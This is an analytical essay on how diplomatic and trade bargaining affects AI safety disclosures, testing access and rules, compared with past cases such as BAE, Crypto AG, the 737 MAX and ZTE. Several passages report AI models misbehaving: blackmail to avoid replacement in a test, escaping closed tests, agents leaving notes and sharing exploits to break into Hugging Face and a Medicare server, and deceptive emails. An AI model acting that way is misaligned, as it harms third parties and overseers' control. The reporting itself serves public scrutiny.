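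BAE made the first attempt to stop the inquiry. In October 2005 the SFO ordered it to disclose its payments to agents and consultants. According to the High Court's judgment in *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008), BAE's solicitors replied in a memorandum marked "strictly private and confidential" that the investigation would harm relations with Saudi Arabia and lose Britain its largest export contract in a decade. The attorney general and the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, went ahead anyway. They took into account Article 5 of an international anti-bribery convention, which forbids signatories to let economic interests or relations with another state influence an investigation.

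In July 2006 the investigators were about to gain access to Swiss bank accounts. "Saudi representatives" then told Prime Minister Tony Blair's chief of staff that unless the inquiry stopped, Saudi Arabia would not buy Britain's Typhoon fighters and would end its close intelligence and diplomatic cooperation. Blair urged the attorney general to reconsider. The British ambassador told Wardle that "British lives on British streets were at risk". Wardle halted the investigation on 14 December, saying he had given no weight to commercial interests.

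This was a trade, because Saudi Arabia would supply intelligence that Britain wanted only if the inquiry ended. Unlike in the AI cases, the company's secrets were the concession. The aircraft order also survived, and Saudi Arabia signed for 72 Typhoons in September 2007.

The British government was slow to admit there had been a threat. When two campaign groups, Corner House Research and the Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged the halt in court, the government's first reply mentioned only "further representations" from the cabinet secretary. The judge who initially refused to hear the case did not know that the representations included an explicit threat. The Sunday Times reported the threat in June 2007, and the government's lawyers later released redacted documents. Even then the government made no specific admission, and its barrister told the judges to proceed on the facts the campaigners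 alleged. Prince Bandar bin Sultan, whom the campaigners named as the source of the threat, had no opportunity to give his account in the case.

### Why the House of Lords allowed the halt

On 10 April 2008 the High Court ruled that Wardle had acted unlawfully. It held that the director must show he had done everything he reasonably could to resist the threat, according to New Law Journal's *Constitutional law* (2008).

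The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed that ruling on 30 July. Parliament had given the director wide discretion over investigations, and the law lords thought the High Court should have asked whether he had stayed within it. The legal blog Head of Legal explains that Lord Bingham's leading opinion started from the public interest test that every prosecutor applies and from the right to life, which meant Wardle could not ignore a real danger to the public. Wardle had met the ambassador three times to assess the threat, and could rely on people who had seen intelligence he had not. He had also testified that he would have stopped the inquiry even if Article 5 forbade it, so the lords did not need to decide what the article meant. Baroness Hale called it "extremely distasteful" that an independent official felt obliged to yield to threats, New Law Journal reported,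 but she accepted that he was convinced of the danger.

This is a reasonable answer to the question of who should decide, but it also shows foreign governments which threats work. Saudi Arabia had simultaneously threatened to drop an aircraft order and to stop sharing information about terrorists. Article 5 would have made it hard to justify stopping the inquiry to save the order, but the second threat gave the director a lawful reason to stop it. The attorney general had rejected much the same arguments in January 2006, when they rested only on British officials' predictions.

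When Britain ended its investigation of BAE, it could not promise that other countries would ignore the evidence. The United States was not part of the bargain, and the SFO's assistant director had warned in December 2006 that the Americans might take up the case. In March 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring to make false statements about its anti-bribery controls and to break arms-export rules, and it paid a $400 million fine. American prosecutors described payments into a Swiss account in connection with the Saudi sales, though BAE did not plead guilty to bribery.

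### Project SHAMROCK and Crypto AG

Two telecom cases show how long a company can hide an arrangement with a government. In both, a government secretly used a company, but there was no bargaining, because no foreign government offered or gave up anything in return.

Project SHAMROCK began in August 1945. Under it, the cable companies RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union gave copies of international telegrams to American military codebreakers and later to the National Security Agency. Their executives worried that this was illegal, and in 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured them that the government would not prosecute. By the early 1970s analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month to read. The agency ended the programme in May 1975, while Frank Church's Senate committee was investigating the intelligence services. That November, thirty years after the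 programme began, Church made the details public over the Ford administration's objections.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company and had it sell machines whose codes the two agencies could break. The Germans left in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Customers had some warning. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, and The Baltimore Sun described the rigging in 1995, but the company denied it and continued to find buyers. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the operation using the CIA's internal history.

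These cases show that neither a company's denial nor the absence of a leaked order is strong evidence that no secret arrangement exists. However, both secrets depended on a few people, and most of Crypto's employees did not know who owned the company. Frontier developers would find it hard to keep such a secret for decades, because they employ many researchers who could resign and speak out, and because outsiders test their models. But they might easily keep one for the time between a summit and the next product launch.

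### Three causes of silence

An AI company may stay silent about a worrying test result for one or more of three reasons. A government may have ordered or asked it to. The company may want to protect its reputation, its lead over competitors or its legal position. Or the information may be dangerous to publish, such as instructions for exploiting an unrepaired flaw.

These causes look alike from outside but tend to leave different evidence. A general government instruction should affect several developers under the same government at about the same time. If the company chose to stay silent, its silence may predate any official interest, and competitors may choose differently. If the reason is security, the company will probably first warn the people who can fix the flaw, then publish more once they have fixed it.

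A government can directly carry out a diplomatic bargain only through an order or request to the company. A company might also keep quiet on its own initiative to please officials, which would be very hard to tell apart from ordinary commercial caution.

### The framework that Washington will not publish

The US administration has kept secret its rules for reviewing frontier models. On 4 August 2026, officials went through the voluntary framework required by the June executive order with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to release the framework. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

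Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The process for measuring a model's cyber abilities is classified. During the government's 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit their own employees' access. Axios' sources could not tell which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether any foreign government would qualify.

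People who otherwise disagree about regulation have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdensome rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Nolan (2026) quotes both in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

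Some of this should stay secret for security reasons. Publishing the exact cyber tests could help attackers, and developers might train their models to stay just below the threshold. But security is a poor reason to withhold the general definition of a covered model or the criteria for choosing partners. If Washington admitted the Japanese government as a trusted partner in the week that Japan signed a trade agreement, outsiders would need published criteria to check whether Japan had qualified on security grounds or had been admitted in exchange for a concession.

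The limit on employees' access could also affect what companies publish. Nolan points out that many governance proposals have overlooked the risk from a company's internal use of an unreleased model, and the limit would reduce that risk. But a developer's own testers need the nearly finished model to write an accurate system card, and they may have less to report if they lose access to it in the last month.

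### What companies still print

Companies continue to publish unflattering findings about their models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, described how the model, in a fictional test scenario, tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. That October the company published a pilot risk report assessing the risk of sabotage by its own models. In September 2026 it reviewed four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. OpenAI researchers explained at a security conference in August how the company's agents had left notes for one another and shared partial exploits before they broke into another company, Hugging Face.

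There is no public evidence that an official has asked a developer to remove a passage from a system card or risk report. Readers might not notice such a removal, since a deleted finding leaves no gap in the text. A California law that took effect in January 2026 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and, as far as they safely can, to describe what they have redacted and why. National security is one of the permitted reasons, so a developer could also cite it for a redaction made for diplomatic purposes.

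Companies withheld or delayed documents well before the bargaining of 2026. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's documentation. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Competition to release models quickly is enough to explain both cases.

#### A measure of the trend

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, tracks what developers disclose. The researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Some concern how the company built its model, including the data, labour and computing power it used. Others cover the model's abilities and risks, or what happens after release.

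| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The researchers changed some indicators after 2024 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall in scores is not a like-for-like comparison. But some companies in both editions also did worse. Meta, which had released its Llama 4 models without a technical report, fell from 60 to 31. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so companies in the same country and industry made very different choices about how much to disclose.

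Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and their models' effects after release. Such information can help competitors and people suing over copyright, which suggests that companies withheld it for their own reasons. The index also predates the export letter and the review framework, so it cannot show the effect of either. If scores in the next edition fell most among the developers whose releases Washington reviews, that would be some evidence of a diplomatic effect.

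### Britain's access to unreleased models

The UK AI Security Institute is probably the strongest government tester of frontier models. It has about 100 employees and £360 million of public money, while CAISI, its American counterpart, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. However, the UK institute has no regulatory power and depends on companies to volunteer their models.

In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The findings gave outsiders an independent check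 on Anthropic's claim that the model was too dangerous for general release.

The institute's findings that summer were more embarrassing for the companies. During cyber tests in July, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. It traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours.

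#### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. The company gave no public reason. British officials told the newspaper that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

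The reported withholding of Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute at first looked like Anthropic's own choice, because the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The Cabinet Office mentioned that test when ITPro asked about Anthropic for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Observers might have suspected that Anthropic was punishing the institute for its findings on Mythos 5.

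On 24 September, Politico's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported a more likely cause. It said the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic's launch announcement had said the company was coordinating with the government to give more domestic and international partners access.

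The evidence therefore favours a government request over a purely commercial decision, but it does not show when officials made the request or how firmly. The official also described the arrangement as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This could fit GPT-6 Astra, if American testers had finished with it first. It fits Mythos Preview less well, since the British institute published its results within a week of that model's announcement, almost two months before the June executive order. The number of models Britain missed is also uncertain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two refusals by Anthropic within a month, whereas Stan named only Mythos 5.1.

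Anthropic could legally have said no to a request, but after the June export letter it had good reason to fear punishment.

#### The reversal

The US reversed its position in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep testing models before release and said that the two governments had worked closely on this. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan was "very confident" of access to the latest models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

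Neither government has said that Britain gave anything in return. Washington had already put cooperation between the two institutes at risk over trade when it suspended the US–UK technology deal. The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less, but he was not speaking for the administration. On this evidence, the request was a security measure and its diplomatic effect was incidental. It still gave Washington leverage, because British officials now know that a phone call from the White House can stop their institute's tests.

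The institute kept publishing despite the three-week public dispute. On 23 October it released *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and its justifications for this were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. In December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both broken into the institute's hardest simulated network with their safeguards off, so the institute evidently still had privileged access to OpenAI's models.

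If the British institute lost access permanently, CAISI could still test the models, but with a much smaller budget and under a framework the public cannot read. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" partly because the British institute has more capacity. But the British institute also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies, and it has a reason to be careful about criticising developers whose next models it wants to see.

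#### The EU's wait

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then the model was about three months old and Anthropic had released its successor, which ENISA did not have. US export controls account for less than three weeks of the wait. The rest included negotiations with Anthropic and the company's coordination with the US government. No public record shows how much time each took.

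ENISA could still use the older model to look for weaknesses in European networks, but it could not affect Anthropic's decision to release the model or warn European companies about it before American companies had used it for months.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server and retrieved both public and non-public files. Australia's government learned of the break-in almost three months later.

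Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from nearly 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody, as far as the records show |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
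| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff, who check that inbox once a day |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the flaw is real |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute |

For about eight weeks, OpenAI does not seem to have known what its agent had done. It found out while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face break-in. At least four more weeks passed before it told anyone in Australia, and another nine days before the news reached the prime minister's office.

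OpenAI says it waited those four weeks because it wanted to finish investigating before fully briefing the agencies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the company now accepts it should have shared its early findings. The delay was therefore the company's choice. Security concerns can justify keeping such a flaw from the public, but they are a reason to tell the server's owner quickly, since only the owner can fix it.

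Nothing in the published record suggests a diplomatic motive. No document or report suggests that American officials knew about the breach before Australia did, or asked OpenAI to delay. The email looks like a routine report of a software flaw. It offered a technical briefing, ended with "Best" and went to an inbox for members of the public, whereas a company managing a diplomatic incident would probably have called a minister.

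Richard Marles, then acting prime minister of Australia, met Sam Altman earlier in September and later said that Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by The Guardian. Nobody has shown whether Altman knew about it at the time. If he knew, he had an opportunity to tell Marles in person and did not. If he didn't know, OpenAI's security team had either kept a breach of an allied government's system from its chief executive or not thought it important enough to pass on.

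Australian government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The public learned of it on 24 September, nearly a week after the prime minister's office did. By then, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had described the incident in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

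The breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. In the United States, the administration's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But a report to Washington would have helped to repair a server in Canberra only if American officials had passed the warning on, and they could have decided when to tell their ally.

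## What happens to safety rules when they become part of the deal?

Australia will be drafting its AI safety law while it depends on American companies for the best models, and the US government has often treated foreign technology rules as trade barriers. Governments have bargained over safety rules before, in aviation, nuclear power and telecoms, with very different results.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

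On 27 February 2019, the Vietnamese airline VietJet ordered 100 Boeing 737 MAX jets at a ceremony in Hanoi while President Trump looked on. American presidents have long promoted Boeing's sales abroad, so the aircraft was already part of US diplomacy. A 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia the previous October, killing 189 people. On 10 March, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

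China's aviation regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March, before any other national authority. The European Union, Britain, Australia and Singapore acted the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it saw no basis for a grounding, and Boeing's chief executive told Trump by phone that the aircraft was safe. The FAA cited new satellite data and evidence from the crash site when it grounded the aircraft on 13 March, hours after Canada did.

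Countries that were not in a trade war with the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within a day of China, which weakens some commentators' suspicion that China moved first because of its own trade war. The FAA's delay is harder to defend, because after the first crash its own analysts had estimated that the unmodified fleet could have about fifteen more fatal accidents over its lifetime. A House committee later blamed weak oversight and Boeing's competition with Airbus, but it did not find that anyone kept the aircraft flying to protect a trade deal.

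The regulators lifted their bans in the opposite order. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX in November 2020 and the European regulator in January 2021. China waited until December 2021, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

The claim that China delayed certification to gain leverage is plausible but unproved. There is good evidence that trade tension affected Boeing's business in China. In September 2021 US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that Beijing was stopping its airlines from buying Boeing aircraft worth tens of billions of dollars, and in April 2025 Boeing's chief executive confirmed that Chinese customers had stopped accepting deliveries because of tariffs. But both statements concern purchases, and nobody has published evidence that Chinese officials held up the technical review for the same reason. The pandemic had also left Chinese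 airlines with little need for more aircraft.

The 737 MAX came back safer. Boeing rewrote MCAS, its flight-control software, to compare two sensors, to act once instead of repeatedly, and never to push the nose down so hard that a pilot couldn't counter it by pulling back. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had worked to avoid. Foreign regulators had usually accepted the FAA's judgement of American aircraft, but this time the Europeans ran their own review. Each regulator had its own engineers to check the repair and could legally keep the aircraft out of its airspace, so a favour from Washington could not have settled the matter.

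### India's nuclear liability law

In 2008 the United States and India signed an agreement that opened India's civil nuclear programme to American companies. Two years later India's parliament passed a liability law that let a nuclear plant's operator recover its costs from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused an accident. In most countries with nuclear power, only the operator pays. Legislators had in mind the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. Many Indians thought the American parent company had paid far too little for it.

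The American reactor makers General Electric and Westinghouse would not build on those terms, and successive US administrations pressed India to change them. In January 2015 President Obama and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a compromise. India would create an insurance pool of 15 billion rupees to cover operators and suppliers, and its government would interpret the law narrowly. The United States reportedly dropped its demand to track the nuclear material it supplied. If so, each government relaxed a safeguard that the other disliked. No American reactor was built afterward, partly because Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017.

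India replaced the law in December 2025. Under the new act, an operator can recover money from a supplier only if their written contract allows it or if someone caused the damage on purpose. The limit on an operator's liability for the largest plants rose from 15 billion rupees to 30 billion. Because the rupee had lost about half its value against the dollar since 2010, each limit was worth roughly $330 million when parliament set it. By comparison, Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $200 billion.

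American pressure was one cause of the change. In February 2025 Trump and Modi issued a joint statement welcoming India's plan to amend the law, and from August Indian exporters faced American tariffs of 50%. The opposition politician Jairam Ramesh accused Modi of passing the act to restore peace with Trump. But India also wanted to increase its nuclear capacity more than tenfold by 2047, which required private money, and Indian component makers also disliked the old clause. No published document shows that India traded the amendment for a tariff cut. On this evidence, Washington used leverage over many years, and the Indian government eventually had its own reasons to agree.

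It is debatable whether India is now less safe. Making one party liable lets victims claim without first proving whose part failed, and the new act gives India's nuclear regulator the statutory basis it lacked. But a reactor designer who will never pay for a defect has less reason to look for one, and the public now carries more of the risk. Liability rules are easy to bargain away because relaxing them brings investment at once, while the losses appear only after an accident.

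### ZTE

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. It paid $892 million and promised to discipline the employees involved. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining them and paid full bonuses to 35 of them, so it banned American firms from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE could not make its products without American chips, and within weeks it stopped most of its operations.

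On 13 May Trump wrote that he and President Xi were working to give ZTE "a way to get back into business, fast". The next day he connected it to the larger trade deal he was negotiating with China. His trade adviser Peter Navarro later called the rescue a "personal favor to the president of China". These statements show that the rescue was tied to negotiations with China, but not that the two sides agreed on a specific exchange. Washington also hoped that Beijing would approve the American chipmaker Qualcomm's purchase of NXP, a Dutch company. Beijing never approved it, and Qualcomm abandoned the purchase that July.

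Commerce lifted the ban on 13 July, on harsh terms. ZTE paid a further $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. For ten years, it also had to pay for a team of compliance officers chosen by Commerce and reporting to it. If ZTE broke the terms during that time, the department could keep the escrow money and impose a new ten-year ban.

The deal left the rule stronger than it had been under the 2017 settlement, with more money at stake and closer supervision, but weaker than under the ban. Commerce had imposed the penalty it had promised for a second offence, and a president removed it because a foreign leader asked. Many senators cared more about that precedent than about the fine. The Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but Congress dropped the provision from the final law.

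### What Anthropic changed in June 2026

Before the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic made several promises and trained a new classifier against the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older, less capable model answers instead. The classifier has also increased the number of harmless requests blocked during ordinary coding and debugging.

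Blocking 99% of attempts is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic replies that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it has other defences, such as looking for patterns of misuse afterwards.

The value of the repair depends on how bad the flaw was. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which its filters had been blocking as a safety margin. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports instead that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. The new classifier closed a dangerous gap if that account is right, but if Anthropic is right,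 it closed a nearly harmless one and made the product worse for programmers, including those who fix vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's version has more published support, because the company named the other models that could do the same things. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Jeffrey Kessler's testimony that the June letter was based on a CAISI evaluation, though CAISI may have judged the safeguards strong and the remaining risk too high. CAISI has not published its findings, so the public has only Anthropic's summary of them.

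#### The promises

The letter that ended the controls was based on commitments from Anthropic as well as on the repair. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three of these commitments from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

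Anthropic's own list is more detailed. The company promised officials expanded access, before general release, to models that advance abilities relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards. It will also assign engineers to work with the government's testers, set aside computing power for official research, and show officials its reports on hackers and other threats before publishing them. Some of this continues pre-release testing that the company had done with the government for nearly two years.

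Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points to a commercial reason for such generosity. Anthropic was preparing to go public after a May funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's products at will.

The June settlement improved safety but also required concessions from the company. Early testing by outsiders is useful even when a company agrees to it under pressure, because the testers may find problems the company missed. The promise to cooperate on future releases looks more like a concession than a safety measure. It has no published limit, so officials could use it to delay a model for reasons unrelated to safety. Giving officials the threat reports first could help them protect a network, but it also gives them time to object to an embarrassing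 passage.

The controls also had a drawback for safety. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work.

The most lasting benefit may come from something that nobody had finished in June. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score four things:

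- How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can already do.
- How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- How much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack.
- How easily someone else could find it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure by Anthropic's account, but high on the first two by the account in Fox Business. If Anthropic's account is right, officials using the scale would have struggled to justify a worldwide ban. A scale that companies write for themselves may be too lenient, and Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, but the two sides would at least have had to argue about the same evidence. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that such decisions need "clear rules and consistent standards", and wants Congress to write them.

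### Trade pressure on European law

The United States has pressed the European Union on its digital laws more openly than it has used AI models in bargaining. In an August 2025 joint statement on trade, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The European Commission insisted the promise did not cover the EU's laws on online platforms. Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries that keep digital taxes or rules he considers discriminatory. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers in Brussels that a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on a more "balanced" approach to digital regulation. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail.

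Lutnick's offer is issue linkage, stated in public by an official, and it would have become a trade if the EU had accepted. The pressure seems to have delayed a decision at least once. In September 2025 the Commission postponed fining Google over its advertising business after the EU's trade commissioner reportedly objected, but it imposed a fine of nearly €3 billion four days later.

The EU's AI Act began taking effect in stages in 2024, and its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to apply in August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

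One piece of evidence connects that proposal to Washington. Shortly before it appeared, the Financial Times quoted a senior EU official saying that the Commission had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the act. The Commission had ruled out any delay as recently as July, so its position changed after that.

But Europe had strong reasons of its own for delay. The bodies writing the technical standards were far behind schedule, so companies did not know exactly what they would have to do. More than forty European firms, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, wanted one too. Lutnick made his offer on steel five days after the proposal, too late to have caused it. American pressure probably made the delay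 easier to propose, but there is no evidence in the public record that it caused the delay.

The postponement also did not change the part of the act that matters most to frontier developers. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If Washington had been bargaining for relief for OpenAI or Anthropic, it would have targeted those duties.

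The EU dropped another proposed safety law altogether. In February 2025, in the same week that Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris, the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, denied that American pressure was the reason, and the proposal's slow progress since 2022 supports her denial. As in India, though, the rule the EU gave up concerned who pays after an accident.

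This history affects how much weight to give an assurance from the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who told Axios in July 2026 that EU legislation was not up for negotiation. A year earlier, he had also said that there would be no pause in the AI Act. The Commission can keep its promise not to negotiate and still soften a law on its own, calling the change simplification. A foreign government that wanted the change then gets it without owing anything in return, and the public never sees a bargain.

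### The American and Chinese talks on AI safety

AI safety was on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. The two governments sometimes gave different accounts of what they had agreed.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors | The governments would hold a dialogue on AI |
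| Washington, September | A dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI | AI should always remain under human control |

The US and Chinese accounts from May differ in substance. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise of a protocol on "best practices". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a few days later the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only the dialogue, which commits the two sides to meet but, unlike a protocol, would not contain rules.

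The firmest text came in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts the dialogue and the channel seventh on a list that also includes a $30 billion tariff arrangement and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The White House published matching commitments, but its fact sheet said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list still called it AI.

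Neither text specifies what the channel is for. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the fact sheet does not define "incident". The United States had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, which might include an American company's agent breaking into a Chinese hospital network. But the published commitments do not specify who would have to call, how soon, or whether the company would have to tell its own government first. OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell Australia, a US ally, about such a break-in.

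A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The American and Soviet navies did better with a narrower agreement in 1972. They named the manoeuvres and signals that worried them and arranged to review incidents every year.

The November agreement on military AI is weaker still. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described it on television the day after the summit, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes the remark about human control to Xi and does not mention military decisions or the incident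 channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails but gives no text. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the promise in their published accounts.

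Neither government much wants binding rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) covers their public disagreement on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

#### Chips for safety

The obvious trade would be American chips for Chinese safety commitments. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, failed partly because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie argues that Washington should again reject such a trade.

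The main argument against the trade is that it is unequal, because delivered chips can't be taken back, while a promise to test models carefully is hard to check from abroad and easy to abandon. The argument for it is that Beijing has little reason to accept burdensome limits if it gets nothing in return. Making each shipment depend on an inspection could reduce the imbalance, but neither country has offered to let the other inspect its developers.

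The two governments do not appear to have made this trade in 2026. Their officials discussed AI during the September trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). But Washington tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement. That may be true because the agreement requires neither side to give up a weapon, admit an inspector or delay a model.

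The talks still have some value. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in September but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Officials who have met are also more likely to contact each other directly.

### When a rule came out stronger

Safety rules did best when negotiators could not satisfy the other side with a promise alone. It helped to have a specific technical test, a monitor from outside the company, and a penalty that stayed in force after the politicians had turned to other issues.

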